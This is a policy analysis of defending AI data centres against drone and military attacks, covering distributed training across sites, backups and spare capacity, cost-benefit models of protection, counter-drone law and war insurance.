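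AI companies worried most that spreading compute over many sites would slow training, because long cables delay the exchange of results between chips. Epoch AI considered an extreme example, a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 American sites on a ring of fibre 4,800 km long. The run would take 100 days and update the model about 1.8 million times, or once every 4.8 seconds. Exchanging the results after each update would take about 0.22 seconds, which would add only about five days to the run even if the chips did nothing else during each exchange.

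To make the exchange that fast, the ring would need about 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that this would cost $410 million, with $290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1 per cent of the cost of constructing the data centres. Real networks may cost more. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth over $10 billion to connect its data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. But Microsoft presumably uses these links for ordinary cloud services too.

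Large developers have split training across sites for some time. Lockwood notes in *Multicluster training* that Google trained its first Gemini model across several sites, and Epoch AI says the company split Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings. Nvidia tested the approach on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, and has added support for it to its training software.

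Epoch AI designed its 23-site network to find enough power, and it does not make training safer from attack. All 23 sites have to finish each step before any can start the next. If each site had a 2 per cent chance of a successful attack in a year, the chance that at least one was hit would be about 37 per cent, and each hit would stop the other 22 until engineers had reorganised the run. The links between sites can also fail. Epoch AI expects companies to keep preferring single campuses while they can find the power, and to use networks mainly for projects above 10 gigawatts.

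### Training that survives the loss of a site

Newer methods let the sites work more independently. In DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing the total change to its copy. If the sites share once every 100 steps instead of after every step, they send about a hundredth as much data. But in the original version, the sites still have to wait for one another at each exchange, so one missing site can hold up the rest.

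*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) removed that wait. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains continuously and sends pieces of its model to a central program, the synchroniser. The synchroniser combines whatever has arrived, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends the result back. If a learner stops sending updates, the synchroniser gives it zero weight and the others keep training. When it returns, it gets an up-to-date copy of the model and resumes training.

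The team tested this by simulating breakdowns among 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the chips spent 88 per cent of their time on useful training, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional method that can drop faulty chips and continue. The resulting models, with 5 billion parameters, were about equally good: they averaged 69.8 and 69.7 on text tests, and 58.6 and 59.4 on tests with images. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a blog post about the same work, gives only 27 per cent for the conventional method, but that figure is for a version that can't drop faulty chips, so 58 per cent is the fairer comparison.

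The links between sites can also be cheap. Douillard reports that the new method would need 0.84 gigabits per second across eight data centres, compared with 198 for conventional training. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model in four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing lines between data centres can often provide.

The method doesn't depend on a missing learner returning, so it should also work when a building is bombed, even though the chips in the simulated failures came back. If one of eight equal sites burned down with 50 days of training left, the other seven could finish in about 57 days. The owner would need to keep a copy of the synchroniser's data elsewhere, in case the synchroniser's own building burned down.

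Spare chips elsewhere could also join a training run. In another test, Google used twice as many learners for parts of a run, which finished in 75 per cent of the usual time. Conventional training gained nothing from the same extra chips because it lost time adding and removing them. Google also mixed chips of two generations without harming the model, so an owner could replace some of the lost capacity with older chips.

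It is uncertain how far these results apply to the largest models. The largest model in the two Google publications has 12 billion parameters, while leading models probably have hundreds of billions or more. *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a version for models above 100 billion parameters, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that such methods perform better relative to ordinary training as models grow. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), Acker, Becker and colleagues caution that earlier tests mostly measured how well a model predicts text and rarely measured how it performs after fine-tuning, the further training that makes it useful. Google's team says it found no harm at that stage.

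Researchers are also improving training over unreliable links. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact averaging across all sites with an approximation, which made training more robust when communication failed.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that training over the internet is growing about twentyfold a year but will probably not reach the scale of leading models this decade, because the small groups doing it won't have enough chips. For now, dispersed training is mainly an option for companies that already own several large sites. Every site also holds a full copy of the model, so adding sites creates more places to steal it from.

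### Copying data is cheap

Protecting a model costs its owner far less than protecting the chips that run it. At an assumed $25 per terabyte a month, storing a copy of a trillion-parameter model, which takes up 2 terabytes, costs $50 a month, while a second 1-gigawatt site costs $38 billion.

A checkpoint from an unfinished training run is larger, perhaps 14 terabytes, because it also holds the information needed to resume training. Sending it to another site over a 10-gigabit line takes about three hours. If the operator sends checkpoints one after another and the training site burns down, the latest complete copy is between three and six hours old. Valued at the $14 million a day that idle equipment costs, the lost progress is worth under $3 million on average. If the only checkpoints were in the building that burned, a fire halfway through a 100-day run would waste about $700 million of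 work.

Data kept at only one site can be lost even without an attack. On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. It stopped 709 government computer systems, including online postal and identity services, and restoring most of them took weeks. The fire also destroyed G-Drive, where civil servants kept their working files. The government had no copy outside the building, so about 125,000 civil servants lost documents, 858 terabytes in all.

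G-Drive could have been backed up elsewhere, although officials said it was too large. A 10-gigabit line could have sent all 858 terabytes to another city in about eight days, and later backups would have needed to copy only the changes. Storage at $25 per terabyte a month would have cost about $257,000 a year, or roughly $2 for each civil servant who lost files.

Daejeon also shows that copying data is not enough to keep services running. Some of the other systems had backups, but few had servers ready at another site to run them, so the public still had to wait. Most of AWS's customers in the Gulf did better because they could resume work in its other regions.

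Where a copy is kept matters as much as having one. Some governments don't allow certain data to leave the country, and in a country as small as Bahrain that can put every copy within reach of the same attack. Estonia avoided this problem in peacetime by keeping copies of its most important state registers in a data centre in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives them protection similar to an embassy's.

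### Spare capacity and faster repair

Computing capacity is expensive to duplicate, but an owner doesn't have to duplicate all of it. AWS's *Zonal services* gives the example of a customer who needs six virtual machines spread over three zones. To survive the loss of one zone without interruption, the customer has to run nine, three in each, which is 50 per cent more. Starting the extra machines only after a failure would be cheaper, but it takes time and relies on control systems that may also be impaired.

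The extra share shrinks as the number of sites grows, because each site holds less compute. The table shows this for an operator that always needs 1 gigawatt, assuming equally sized sites and a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt.

| Number of sites | Spare capacity to survive the loss of one | Cost | Spare capacity to survive the loss of two | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | $19 billion | 200% | $76 billion |
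| 5 | 25% | $9.5 billion | 67% | $25 billion |
| 10 | 11% | $4.2 billion | 25% | $9.5 billion |
| 20 | 5% | $2 billion | 11% | $4.2 billion |

The best economic argument for dispersal is probably that an operator with ten sites can afford to keep a service running when one fails. Spreading compute over ten sites does not by itself reduce the average loss.

An operator can train models on the spare chips and pause the training when another site goes down. On Song and colleagues' figures, training is worth far less per unit of electricity than guaranteed service, so keeping a reserve may mean delaying some training rather than leaving billions of dollars of chips unused. This works only if the training chips are suitable for serving users and the site has enough outside fibre to carry the traffic.

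Faster repair lowers the average loss however many sites there are. If the owner of a 1-gigawatt site can replace its power and cooling equipment in two months instead of six, the loss from idle chips and networking falls from about $2.6 billion to $870 million. If the same capacity were spread over five sites, an attack on one of them would cost about $520 million over six months, or $170 million over two, but there would be five places where such an attack could happen.

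The quickest way to shorten repairs is to keep spare parts in stock, and an owner of many similar sites can share one set among them. Suppose a company has ten 200-megawatt sites and stores enough power and cooling equipment to refit one. At the Russian prices used earlier, the spares would cost $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion, or 2 to 3 per cent of the $76 billion cost of all ten sites. Sharing spares requires the sites to use the same equipment, so a single software flaw may stop all ten. The owner can reduce that danger by using the same transformers and pumps everywhere but different control systems.

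Companies can also share a reserve by agreeing in advance to take each other's customers. This is cheap in peacetime because several of them are unlikely to need help at once. During a campaign of attacks, several probably will need it at once, and spare space may be as scarce as it was in Moscow when drones hit the Yandex sites.

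## How much protection is worth paying for?

A protective measure is worth buying if it reduces the expected annual loss by more than its annual cost. With invented but plausible figures for a $30 billion site, a measure that costs $50 million a year pays for itself if the yearly chance of an attempted attack exceeds a threshold between 1.7 and 6.7 per cent, depending on how much damage the attack would do. The chance is probably much higher than this range in a war zone and much lower in most peaceful countries, but nobody can measure it well. Attackers also respond to protection, so a measure that saves one owner money may do nothing for owners as a group.

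### The sum for a single site

Let p be the chance that someone attempts an attack in a given year, L the loss if the attack succeeds, and C the yearly cost of the measure. Let s₀ be the chance that an attempt succeeds without the measure, and s₁ the chance with it. The expected annual loss is p × s₀ × L without the measure and p × s₁ × L with it. The measure pays if the difference is larger than its cost:

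p × (s₀ − s₁) × L > C

Suppose a successful attack destroys 5 per cent of a $30 billion site, about one hall in twenty, so L is $1.5 billion. A measure that costs $50 million a year lowers an attack's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.3. It saves an average of $750 million per attempt (0.5 × $1.5 billion), so it breaks even when p is 50/750, or 6.7 per cent, which is one attempt every 15 years. If the fire spreads and the loss is $6 billion, the break-even p falls to 1.7 per cent, or one attempt every 60 years.

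The table gives the most that an owner should pay each year for the same measure at other values of p.

| Yearly chance of an attempt | If the loss is $1.5 billion | If the loss is $6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.75 million | $3 million |
| 1% | $7.5 million | $30 million |
| 5% | $37.5 million | $150 million |
| 20% | $150 million | $600 million |
| 50% | $375 million | $1.5 billion |

The answer also depends on how well the measure works. If it lowers the chance of success only to 0.6, the break-even p at the smaller loss rises from 6.7 to 16.7 per cent.

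Each additional measure needs its own test. Suppose a second measure also costs $50 million a year but lowers the chance of success only from 0.3 to 0.2. At the smaller loss, it breaks even at a p of 33 per cent. Together, the two measures break even at 11 per cent, so an owner who tests only the package could buy the second measure even when it costs more than it saves.

Some costs of protection are easy to miss. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, estimated that the United States had raised its yearly spending on domestic counterterrorism by $75 billion since 2001. That figure leaves out nearly $50 billion a year in other costs, such as the time passengers spend in airport security queues. At a data centre, strict access rules can impose a similar cost by leaving expensive chips idle.

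The price of a drone affects how often an attacker can try, although it isn't in the formula. Suppose a raid by 20 drones costs $700,000 and the attacker keeps trying until one raid succeeds. This takes an average of 1.25 raids ($875,000) without the measure and 3.3 raids ($2.3 million) with it. The owner has spent $50 million a year to add about $1.5 million to the attacker's costs, and has only delayed the loss. The delay is useful if someone else can stop the attacks in the meantime.

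Writing for the Modern War Institute, Mitchell argues that a defender should compare the cost of an interceptor with the loss it prevents, L. This argument leaves out the probability of an attack, p. That is reasonable when a missile is already on its way, but an owner who has to buy protection years in advance must account for p as well.

### Twenty sites and one attacker

Now suppose there are 20 such sites and an attacker strikes at most one of them in a year. Protecting all of them costs $1 billion a year. If an attack would cause the smaller loss, this is not worth the cost, because protection would save only $750 million on average even if an attack were certain. If it would cause the larger loss, protection saves $3 billion per attack, so it is worth the cost if the chance of an attack on any of the 20 is above 33 per cent a year.

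Protecting only ten sites costs half as much, $500 million. If the attacker chooses a site at random and doesn't switch, this also saves half as much, so the threshold stays at 33 per cent. But if the attacker can see which sites are protected and has no preference among them, it will attack one of the other ten, and the $500 million is wasted. If half of the attackers who would have chosen a protected site switch to an unprotected one, the threshold rises to 67 per cent.

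Attackers have switched targets in this way. Mueller (2010), in *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland*, mentions suicide bombers in Israel who found shopping malls well guarded and blew themselves up in the street instead. He also criticises an American programme to protect about 200 important bridges, because terrorists could instead attack any of some 590,000 highway overpasses.

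Mueller concludes that planners should compare any protection with doing nothing and using the money saved to rebuild and compensate victims. An owner who put aside $50 million a year would have $1.5 billion after 30 years, even without interest, enough to replace the lost hall in the example.

His argument is weaker for AI data centres than for most buildings. It relies on a huge number of similar targets, and he counts about five million commercial buildings in the United States. But in Epoch AI's November ranking, only one operating AI data centre had more than a gigawatt of computing power. He also assumes that owners can rebuild fairly quickly at a tolerable cost, as the Pentagon did after 2001. An AI data centre might wait years for a large transformer, and AWS had still not restored its Gulf sites after six months.

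The assumption of one attack a year also fails in a war. Drones hit three of Yandex's sites in four nights, for example. If a war brings five attacks in a year, protecting all 20 sites saves $3.75 billion even at the smaller loss. The protection then pays for itself on average if the chance of such a war is above 27 per cent a year. A Gulf state might put the chance that high today, but a Nordic one would not.

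### When protection makes things worse

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who divides resources among several sites before an attacker chooses one. The attacker can see the protection, but the defender doesn't know how much the attacker values each site. The attacker multiplies the value it places on each site by the chance of success there, and attacks the site with the highest result.

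Suppose losing a small government data centre in a capital city would cost $1 billion, and losing a remote AI campus would cost $6 billion. An attacker who wants publicity values the small site at 4 and the campus at 3 on its own scale. If an attack on either has a 0.8 chance of success, the expected value to the attacker is 3.2 for the small site and 2.4 for the campus, so it attacks the small site. The expected loss is $0.8 billion. If the defender then lowers the chance of success at the small site to 0.3, the expected value of attacking it falls to 1.2, and the attacker chooses the campus instead. The expected loss rises to $4.8 billion, even before counting the cost of the protection.

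Bier and colleagues therefore find that it is sometimes best to leave a site undefended. In an earlier paper, also titled *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) explained what this means for policy. If there are many equally valuable sites and the defender can't tell which one the attacker prefers, adding more sites makes an attack on any one of them less likely, but doesn't reduce the cost of protecting each one. Once there are enough sites, a government should protect none of them individually. If one site is much more likely to be attacked than the others, the government should concentrate on that one.

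Politicians find this advice hard to follow. Bier notes that a funding formula guaranteed every American state 0.75 per cent of federal preparedness grants, whatever its risk. A programme for the highest-risk cities grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. A government that protects AI data centres will probably face similar pressure from every region that has one.

Armies make such choices more readily. When Iran fired 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in October 2024, Israel saved interceptors by letting through some missiles that it expected to do less damage, according to Mitchell.

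Protection can be more effective when the target has symbolic value. If Iran wants to hit Stargate UAE itself, because of its American partners and its fame, it won't settle for a telecoms building in Dubai, so protecting Stargate diverts fewer attacks to other sites. With a 10 per cent yearly chance of an attempt on Stargate, the $50 million measure would save $75 million at the smaller loss and $300 million at the larger.

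But attackers who want publicity may be satisfied with a burning wall, so a measure that only limits the damage won't discourage them. Bier adds that some attackers may prefer a well-defended target because hitting it is more impressive. Visible protection could raise p for these attackers, but Bier and colleagues' model excludes such a preference.

In the model, announcing protection is generally better than hiding it, because an attacker who knows about it may choose a less damaging target or give up. Secrecy is better when a defender has too few units to protect every target. Bier's example is armed air marshals, who can deter hijackers on every flight if nobody knows which flights they are on. Similarly, a country with five mobile air-defence crews could deter attacks on all 20 of its data centres by keeping the crews' locations secret.

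Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studied a related dilemma in which the owner knows which sites are weak but the attacker doesn't. Protecting a weak site reduces the damage there, but the attacker may infer from the new protection that the site was weak.

Some measures protect every site at once, which is why Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) includes border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations in its analysis. Suppose $500 million a year of shared air defence stops a quarter of attacks before they reach any of the 20 sites. At the larger loss, it saves an average of $1.2 billion per attempted attack, so it is worth paying for if the annual chance of an attempt is above 42 per cent. Spending the same amount on only ten of the sites achieves nothing against an attacker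 who can freely switch to the other ten. Shared air defence may also protect ports, power stations and homes, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

### Owners who decide alone

If 20 different companies own the 20 sites, they may spend too much on protection. Suppose the chance of an attack is 25 per cent a year, the loss is $6 billion, and the attacker always prefers an unprotected site. Without protection, each owner expects to lose $60 million a year (0.25/20 × 0.8 × $6 billion). An owner who pays $50 million for protection sends the attacker elsewhere and saves $10 million. The other 19 are now slightly more likely to be hit, so they have even more reason to pay.

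Once all 20 owners have paid for protection, the attacker has no unprotected site to switch to. Each owner now has an expected annual loss of $22.5 million and pays $50 million a year for protection, a total of $12.5 million more than if nobody had bought it. No owner can safely stop paying, because the only unprotected site would attract every attack and have an expected annual loss of $1.2 billion. A single owner of all 20 sites would not have bought the protection, since it costs $1 billion a year and prevents $750 million of losses.

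Bier calls it a "security race" when owners pay to push attacks on to one another. Such a race would raise defenders' spending even if attackers had no advantage, so defenders' higher military spending isn't clear evidence that attackers have one, although Lohn mentions that people have taken it that way.

Owners may also spend too little, because they don't bear the whole loss. If an attack costs the owner $1.5 billion and its customers another $1 billion, society gains from the $50 million measure when p is above 4 per cent, but the owner will buy it only when p is above 6.7 per cent. A contract that excludes liability for drone attacks, like the one Yandex introduced, widens this gap.

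Where sites depend on one another, an owner's carelessness also harms the others. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described this as a weakest-link problem, using the example of an island where each resident builds the sea wall on their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so nobody gains by building higher than the lowest wall. Data centres that share a login system are similar. If 19 operators protect their passwords and one doesn't, an intruder may be able to reach all 20 sites. The best use of the next million dollars is then to help the careless operator.

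Owners are likely to spend too much on visible barriers that push attackers elsewhere, and too little on backups and shared software security, where much of the benefit goes to others. A government that subsidised all protection equally would worsen the overspending on barriers.

### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who gains if attacker and defender both increase their spending in proportion. They found that in ground invasions and some cyber attacks, more spending by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A wall along half a border is worth much less than half of a complete wall, because an army can go round it. Protecting ten of the 20 data centres is similar.

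Their model of cyber attacks assumes a system has a fixed number of unknown flaws. Each side finds flaws at random, and the attacker can use only those that the defender hasn't found. If the attacker finds A of the N flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D)/N usable flaws. With ten flaws, the results are as follows.

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
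|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

If AI helps attackers and defenders find software flaws faster, it might help attackers at first and defenders in the end. This assumes that no new flaws appear and that every flaw found gets fixed. Many building controls run outdated software, so their owners could wait a long time to benefit.

Missile defence lacks the second stage in their analysis. A defender who fires one interceptor at each of 20 missiles and stops 90 per cent lets two through on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, 20 get through, but the target is still the same size. To prevent this, the defender would have to fill the sky with interceptors, which would get in each other's way.

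Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might be able to hold off attacking drones, because defenders can wait in the air, coordinate and stop several attackers in turn. But they call this "far from certain", so a data centre's owner shouldn't assume that matching an enemy's spending on drones will keep the site safe.

### Estimating p

Owners can learn little about small probabilities from a few years without an attempt. Suppose 20 sites have gone three years without one, which is 60 site-years. If p were 6.7 per cent, the chance of seeing no attempts would be only 1.6 per cent, so the owners could fairly safely rule that value out. If p were 1.7 per cent, the chance would be 36 per cent. The owners therefore can't use the record to settle whether the $50 million measure pays for itself at the larger loss, or to estimate the risk if a war starts next year.

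Government agencies have trouble with this too. Mueller and Stewart cite a 2010 National Research Council review, which found that the US Department of Homeland Security analysed natural hazards well but had no adequate method for terrorism. Insurance prices also provide some evidence about p.

Mueller and Stewart calculate how many attacks a measure would have to prevent to justify its cost, then ask whether that number is believable. This avoids having to estimate the probability of an attack directly. To be justified, the extra $75 billion a year would have to prevent about 150 attacks a year like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, at an estimated $500 million in losses each. They find that implausible, but they think stronger cockpit doors on aircraft are probably worth their cost.

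The same test works for data centres. If p is 6.7 per cent at each of 20 sites, we would expect more than one serious attempt a year across them. If p is 1.7 per cent, we would expect one every three years. In a peaceful country, more than one a year would be very surprising, but one every three years is harder to dismiss. Both values of p are too low for Yandex or an operator in Kyiv.

A single average for p can hide the difference between war and peace. Suppose a site has a 2 per cent chance of being in a war each year. The chance of an attempt is 50 per cent in a war year and 0.1 per cent in a peaceful year. The average is 1.1 per cent, so the $50 million measure costs more than it saves, even at the larger loss. But in a war year it would be worth $375 million to $1.5 billion.

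In that situation, the best measure is one the owner can add when war looks likely. If the owner paid the $50 million only in war years, the average cost would be $1 million a year, and the average saving at least $7.5 million. But the owner may not have time to add it. Drones damaged AWS's sites the morning after the air strikes on Iran began, and interceptors are hardest to buy when everyone needs them. The owner would have to arrange equipment, crews and permits beforehand, which costs something every year but much less than full protection.

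A planner who is unsure of p should still account for the worse possibilities. If the planner is 90 per cent sure that p is 0.1 per cent but sees a 10 per cent chance that it is 20 per cent, the average is 2.1 per cent. The $50 million measure is then worth its cost at the larger loss, almost entirely because of the unlikely case. Mueller warns that thinking about the worst case often leads people to forget probability and accept any cost. A planner can avoid this by writing down how likely the bad case is and weighting it by that probability.

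### Measures that pay at almost any p

The table compares six measures for a 1-gigawatt site. It spreads building costs over 20 years at 8 per cent interest. The costs of fire walls and the air-defence crew are guesses, as are the effects of the last three measures.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Assumed benefit | Break-even yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare transformer | $1 million | Avoids about $1 billion of idle time | 0.1% (loss of the transformer) |
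| Checkpoints copied to another site | $1 million, with staff and data line | Saves $700 million of training progress | 0.14% (loss of the local copy) |
| Fire walls between halls | $10 million | Saves $3.9 billion when a fire would have spread | 0.3% (a large fire) |
| Air-defence crew with radar | $20 million | Chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.3 | 0.7–2.7% (an attempt) |
| Shelters and concrete | $61–122 million | Chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.3 | 2–16% (an attempt) |
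| Burial | $370–490 million | Chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.1 | 9–47% (an attempt) |

The ranges for the last three reflect losses of $1.5 billion to $6 billion, and also the range of costs for shelters and burial.

Spare transformers, copied checkpoints and fire walls are worth buying over the widest range of p, partly because they also help after accidents. If faulty batteries and other accidents caused a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of a large fire, fire walls would pay for themselves even without attacks. These measures are also hard to see from outside, so they are unlikely to divert an attacker to another data centre.

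Cheap measures can be more effective than expensive ones. Mueller and Stewart cite a study of shopping centres in which encouraging people to report suspicious packages reduced risk by 60 per cent, while costly bag searches at the entrances reduced it by 15 per cent.

An owner in a peaceful country who buys the cheap measures first has less reason to buy the expensive ones later. If fire walls reduce the loss from $6 billion to $1.5 billion, the break-even p for shelters rises from 2–4 per cent to 8–16 per cent.

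In a country where p is 20 per cent, shelters save more than they cost across the whole range of losses in the table. At the larger loss, burial also saves more than it costs when compared with no protection. But it costs at least $245 million a year more than shelters and saves only $240 million a year more (20 per cent × 0.2 × $6 billion). Burial makes more sense if the owner expects large missiles.

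## Who may defend a data centre, and who pays?

A private company in the United States or Britain may watch for drones over its data centre, but it generally may not jam them or shoot them down. Since December 2025 American law has let trained state and local police do so, a power previously limited to federal agencies. But police can't stop a military strike, and ordinary insurance usually excludes war, so the owner, its customers or taxpayers bear the loss. How they should share the cost of protection depends on who would suffer from an attack and what protection an owner can legally buy.

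### What an owner may do about a drone

Aviation law usually forbids jamming or shooting down drones without official permission, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*, a translation of a Scientific American article. In the United States this is partly because, according to Flashpoint, regulators class drones as aircraft, and damaging an aircraft can be a federal crime. Another American law forbids deliberately interfering with licensed radio communications. Britain has similar offences.

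There are good reasons for these rules. A jammer can disrupt the neighbours' phones or an aircraft's navigation, a bullet that misses a drone can hit a bystander, and a guard may mistake a surveyor's drone for an attacker's.

Owners may put up screens and watch the sky with radar and cameras. In IT Brew's *Drones are introducing “three-dimensional” security risks*, Tom Patterson of the consultancy Accenture also recommends scanning for drones' radio signals. An American owner should ask a lawyer first, because federal agencies warned in 2020 that intercepting the content of a drone's signals may break wiretapping laws. Scanning also misses drones that send no signals.

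Detection gives an owner little time. A small drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 3 km in 3 minutes 20 seconds, while a police car 8 km away takes eight minutes to arrive at 60 km/h. Police who have the power to stop a drone are therefore useful mainly if they are already at the site. Otherwise the owner can only use the warning to move staff to safety and protect data.

The legal limit matters less against long-range military drones, because stopping them is normally the air force's job. But it rules out some protection that owners could afford. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost up to $3,000, and an American start-up wants to sell automatic ones to data centres. An American owner who launched one at an intruding drone would probably break the law.

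### What the American defence act changed

The new police powers come from the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. Previously, only federal agencies such as the FBI and the defence department had explicit authority to disable drones, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats*. Any state, local, tribal or territorial police force or prison agency can now qualify for that authority. SecurityInfoWatch's *Safer Skies Act paves the way for drone defense in the US* quotes the act as covering credible threats to "people, facilities, and assets" as well as to critical infrastructure. So a private data centre seems to be eligible for police protection whether or not the government lists it as critical infrastructure.

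The justice and homeland security departments issued the detailed rules on 1 July 2026. Police need one certificate to detect drones and warn their pilots, and another, from an FBI training centre, to disable or destroy the drones, according to *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Police may use only approved technology and must have a plan for each operation. They must also report any action against a drone within 48 hours (Wakefield, Inman and colleagues, *Drones and National Security*, 2026).

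Permission to jam is less secure. On 2 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, gave qualifying police forces permission for 180 days, until about the end of December. It argued that police who work within the federal programme share the federal government's exemption from the law against interference. CTIA, the mobile phone industry's trade association, replied in August that Congress had not extended this exemption to police and that police act independently of the federal government. It asked for safeguards and, at a minimum, a closely monitored trial first.

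CTIA has an interest in the outcome because jammers could disrupt its members' networks, but its legal argument is serious. If CTIA wins, police may have to use methods other than jamming.

The act gives owners no power to stop drones themselves, according to *The SAFER SKIES Act Explained* by the drone supplier UVT. They can plan with the police, and *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*, by the law firm Woods Rogers, suggests they might gain direct powers later. The two departments must report to Congress by 18 December 2026, a year after the act became law, and their report must cover how to extend counter-drone powers to owners of critical infrastructure, according to AAAE's *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement*.

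The FCC's exemption also covers private parties acting for a federal agency that has counter-drone powers. A contractor might therefore defend a data centre if such an agency took responsibility for it. That seems safer than letting every owner jam drones at will, because the agency could set the rules and answer for mistakes.

The Federal Aviation Administration has also proposed letting certain facilities request limits on drone flights nearby. In *Drones are the next big security challenge for critical infrastructure*, Swisher (2026), whose company sells airspace monitoring, says the proposal shows that the agency recognises drones have changed the security of critical sectors. A no-fly zone wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but it would make police more confident that anyone flying a drone inside it meant harm.

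For now, much of the defence of data centres depends on local police forces, some of which have only a few officers. Police1's *Protecting America’s data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* argues that operators should help with training, exercises and equipment. It quotes the sheriff of Loudoun County, Virginia, who wants to test whether dispatchers can reach the right person at a data centre at two in the morning. Such a test costs almost nothing and would also help prepare for a fire.

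### What critical status changes

Britain named data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024, a category that already included energy and water. The government promised a team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to its security agencies and coordination with the emergency services. The designation neither gives owners the right to jam a drone nor guarantees them air defence.

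A British bill introduced in November 2025 goes further on cyber security. It would regulate data centres of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for itself.

The European Union's directive on critical entities covers physical threats such as sabotage, but exempts digital companies from most of its duties. It still required member states to identify critical entities, including those in digital infrastructure, by July 2026. Data centres are instead covered by NIS2, a cyber security directive that requires operators to manage risks to their systems, including the physical environment, and to report serious incidents. Mondaq's *Why Data Centers Are High-value Targets For Cyber Attacks* adds that operators can't use a lease to pass responsibility for power and cooling on to tenants.

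NIS2's definition of a data centre service excludes sites that a company runs only for its own purposes. An AI company that trained its models in its own building might therefore not have these duties, unless another part of the law, such as the rules for cloud providers, applied to it. The British bill would cover large sites of this kind.

Russia has taken the harshest approach. In late August 2026 President Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its operator fails to protect it adequately, including from drones. Antoniuk, citing Russian media, reports that the rules affect data centres, especially those that host systems for government agencies, banks and big service providers.

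The decree gives owners a strong reason to spend money on protection, but changing a company's management doesn't itself stop drones. The first strike on Yandex came about six weeks after the decree was signed, but Russian companies expect new protection to take 6 to 12 months. An owner who does everything the state asks can still lose a building if the air force fails to stop an attack.

The United States has 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and data centres are not a sector of their own. In April 2026 witnesses told a House subcommittee that no single federal agency was clearly responsible for understanding the risk to data centres or leading the response to an attack, according to Skopenow (2026), a security software vendor. The American Security Project wants AI data centres to become the 17th sector, with minimum federal standards for physical and cyber security. The advocacy group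 Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a similar status for the whole AI industry, which would give the industry access to federal resources, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026).

In the November 2026 CSIS paper *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, Rajic (2026) urges policymakers to consider protecting the physical infrastructure as data centres expand.

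The American standards agency NIST has drafted security guidance for AI data centres. The guidance is voluntary, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* predicts that parts of it will reach government contracts, as earlier NIST guidance has. The government could then demand better protection as a customer, without a new law. But the draft concentrates on the computing environment, so it would do little against drones.

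| Place | Status of data centres | Main effect | What owners still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No sector of their own | Trained police may stop drones; security guidance is voluntary | Power to stop drones themselves |
| Britain | Critical national infrastructure since 2024 | Help from officials and security agencies | Power to stop drones, guaranteed air defence |
| European Union | Part of a critical sector, but exempt from most duties on critical entities | Duties to manage risks and report incidents under NIS2 | A common EU right to stop drones |
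| Russia | Critical-infrastructure rules affect important sites | The state may take temporary control of poorly protected sites | Any assurance that spending will prevent a strike |

Making data centres a separate critical infrastructure sector in the United States would mainly settle which agency is in charge. That would be useful, but it wouldn't provide a radar or a crew. India already classes data centres with sensitive workloads as critical, and *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield* (Jain, 2026) points out that legal status alone can't protect them from long-range drones.

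### What insurance pays for

Amazon reportedly gave its cloud customers about $150 million in credits after the March strikes. *Amazon loses $150M after drones hit its data centers* (Caplan-Fisher, 2026), citing Forbes, reports that insurance did not cover the damage. The supporting quotation, from a specialist at the insurance broker Gallagher, describes what policies "typically" exclude, so it is good evidence about the market but weaker evidence about Amazon's own contract.

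Standard property, cyber and business-interruption policies usually exclude war, according to Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover*. One attack can hit hundreds of customers at once, so insurers prefer to sell war cover separately. Terrorism cover isn't a substitute. A Dubai hotel that caught fire early in the war was insured against terrorism and sabotage but had not paid extra for a political violence policy, which explicitly covers war. Many Gulf businesses had dropped war cover in recent years to save money.

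The price rose steeply within weeks of the first strikes.

| | Before the war | About a month into it | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million of cover against war and terrorism | $250,000 a year | $5 million a year | Aon, a broker |
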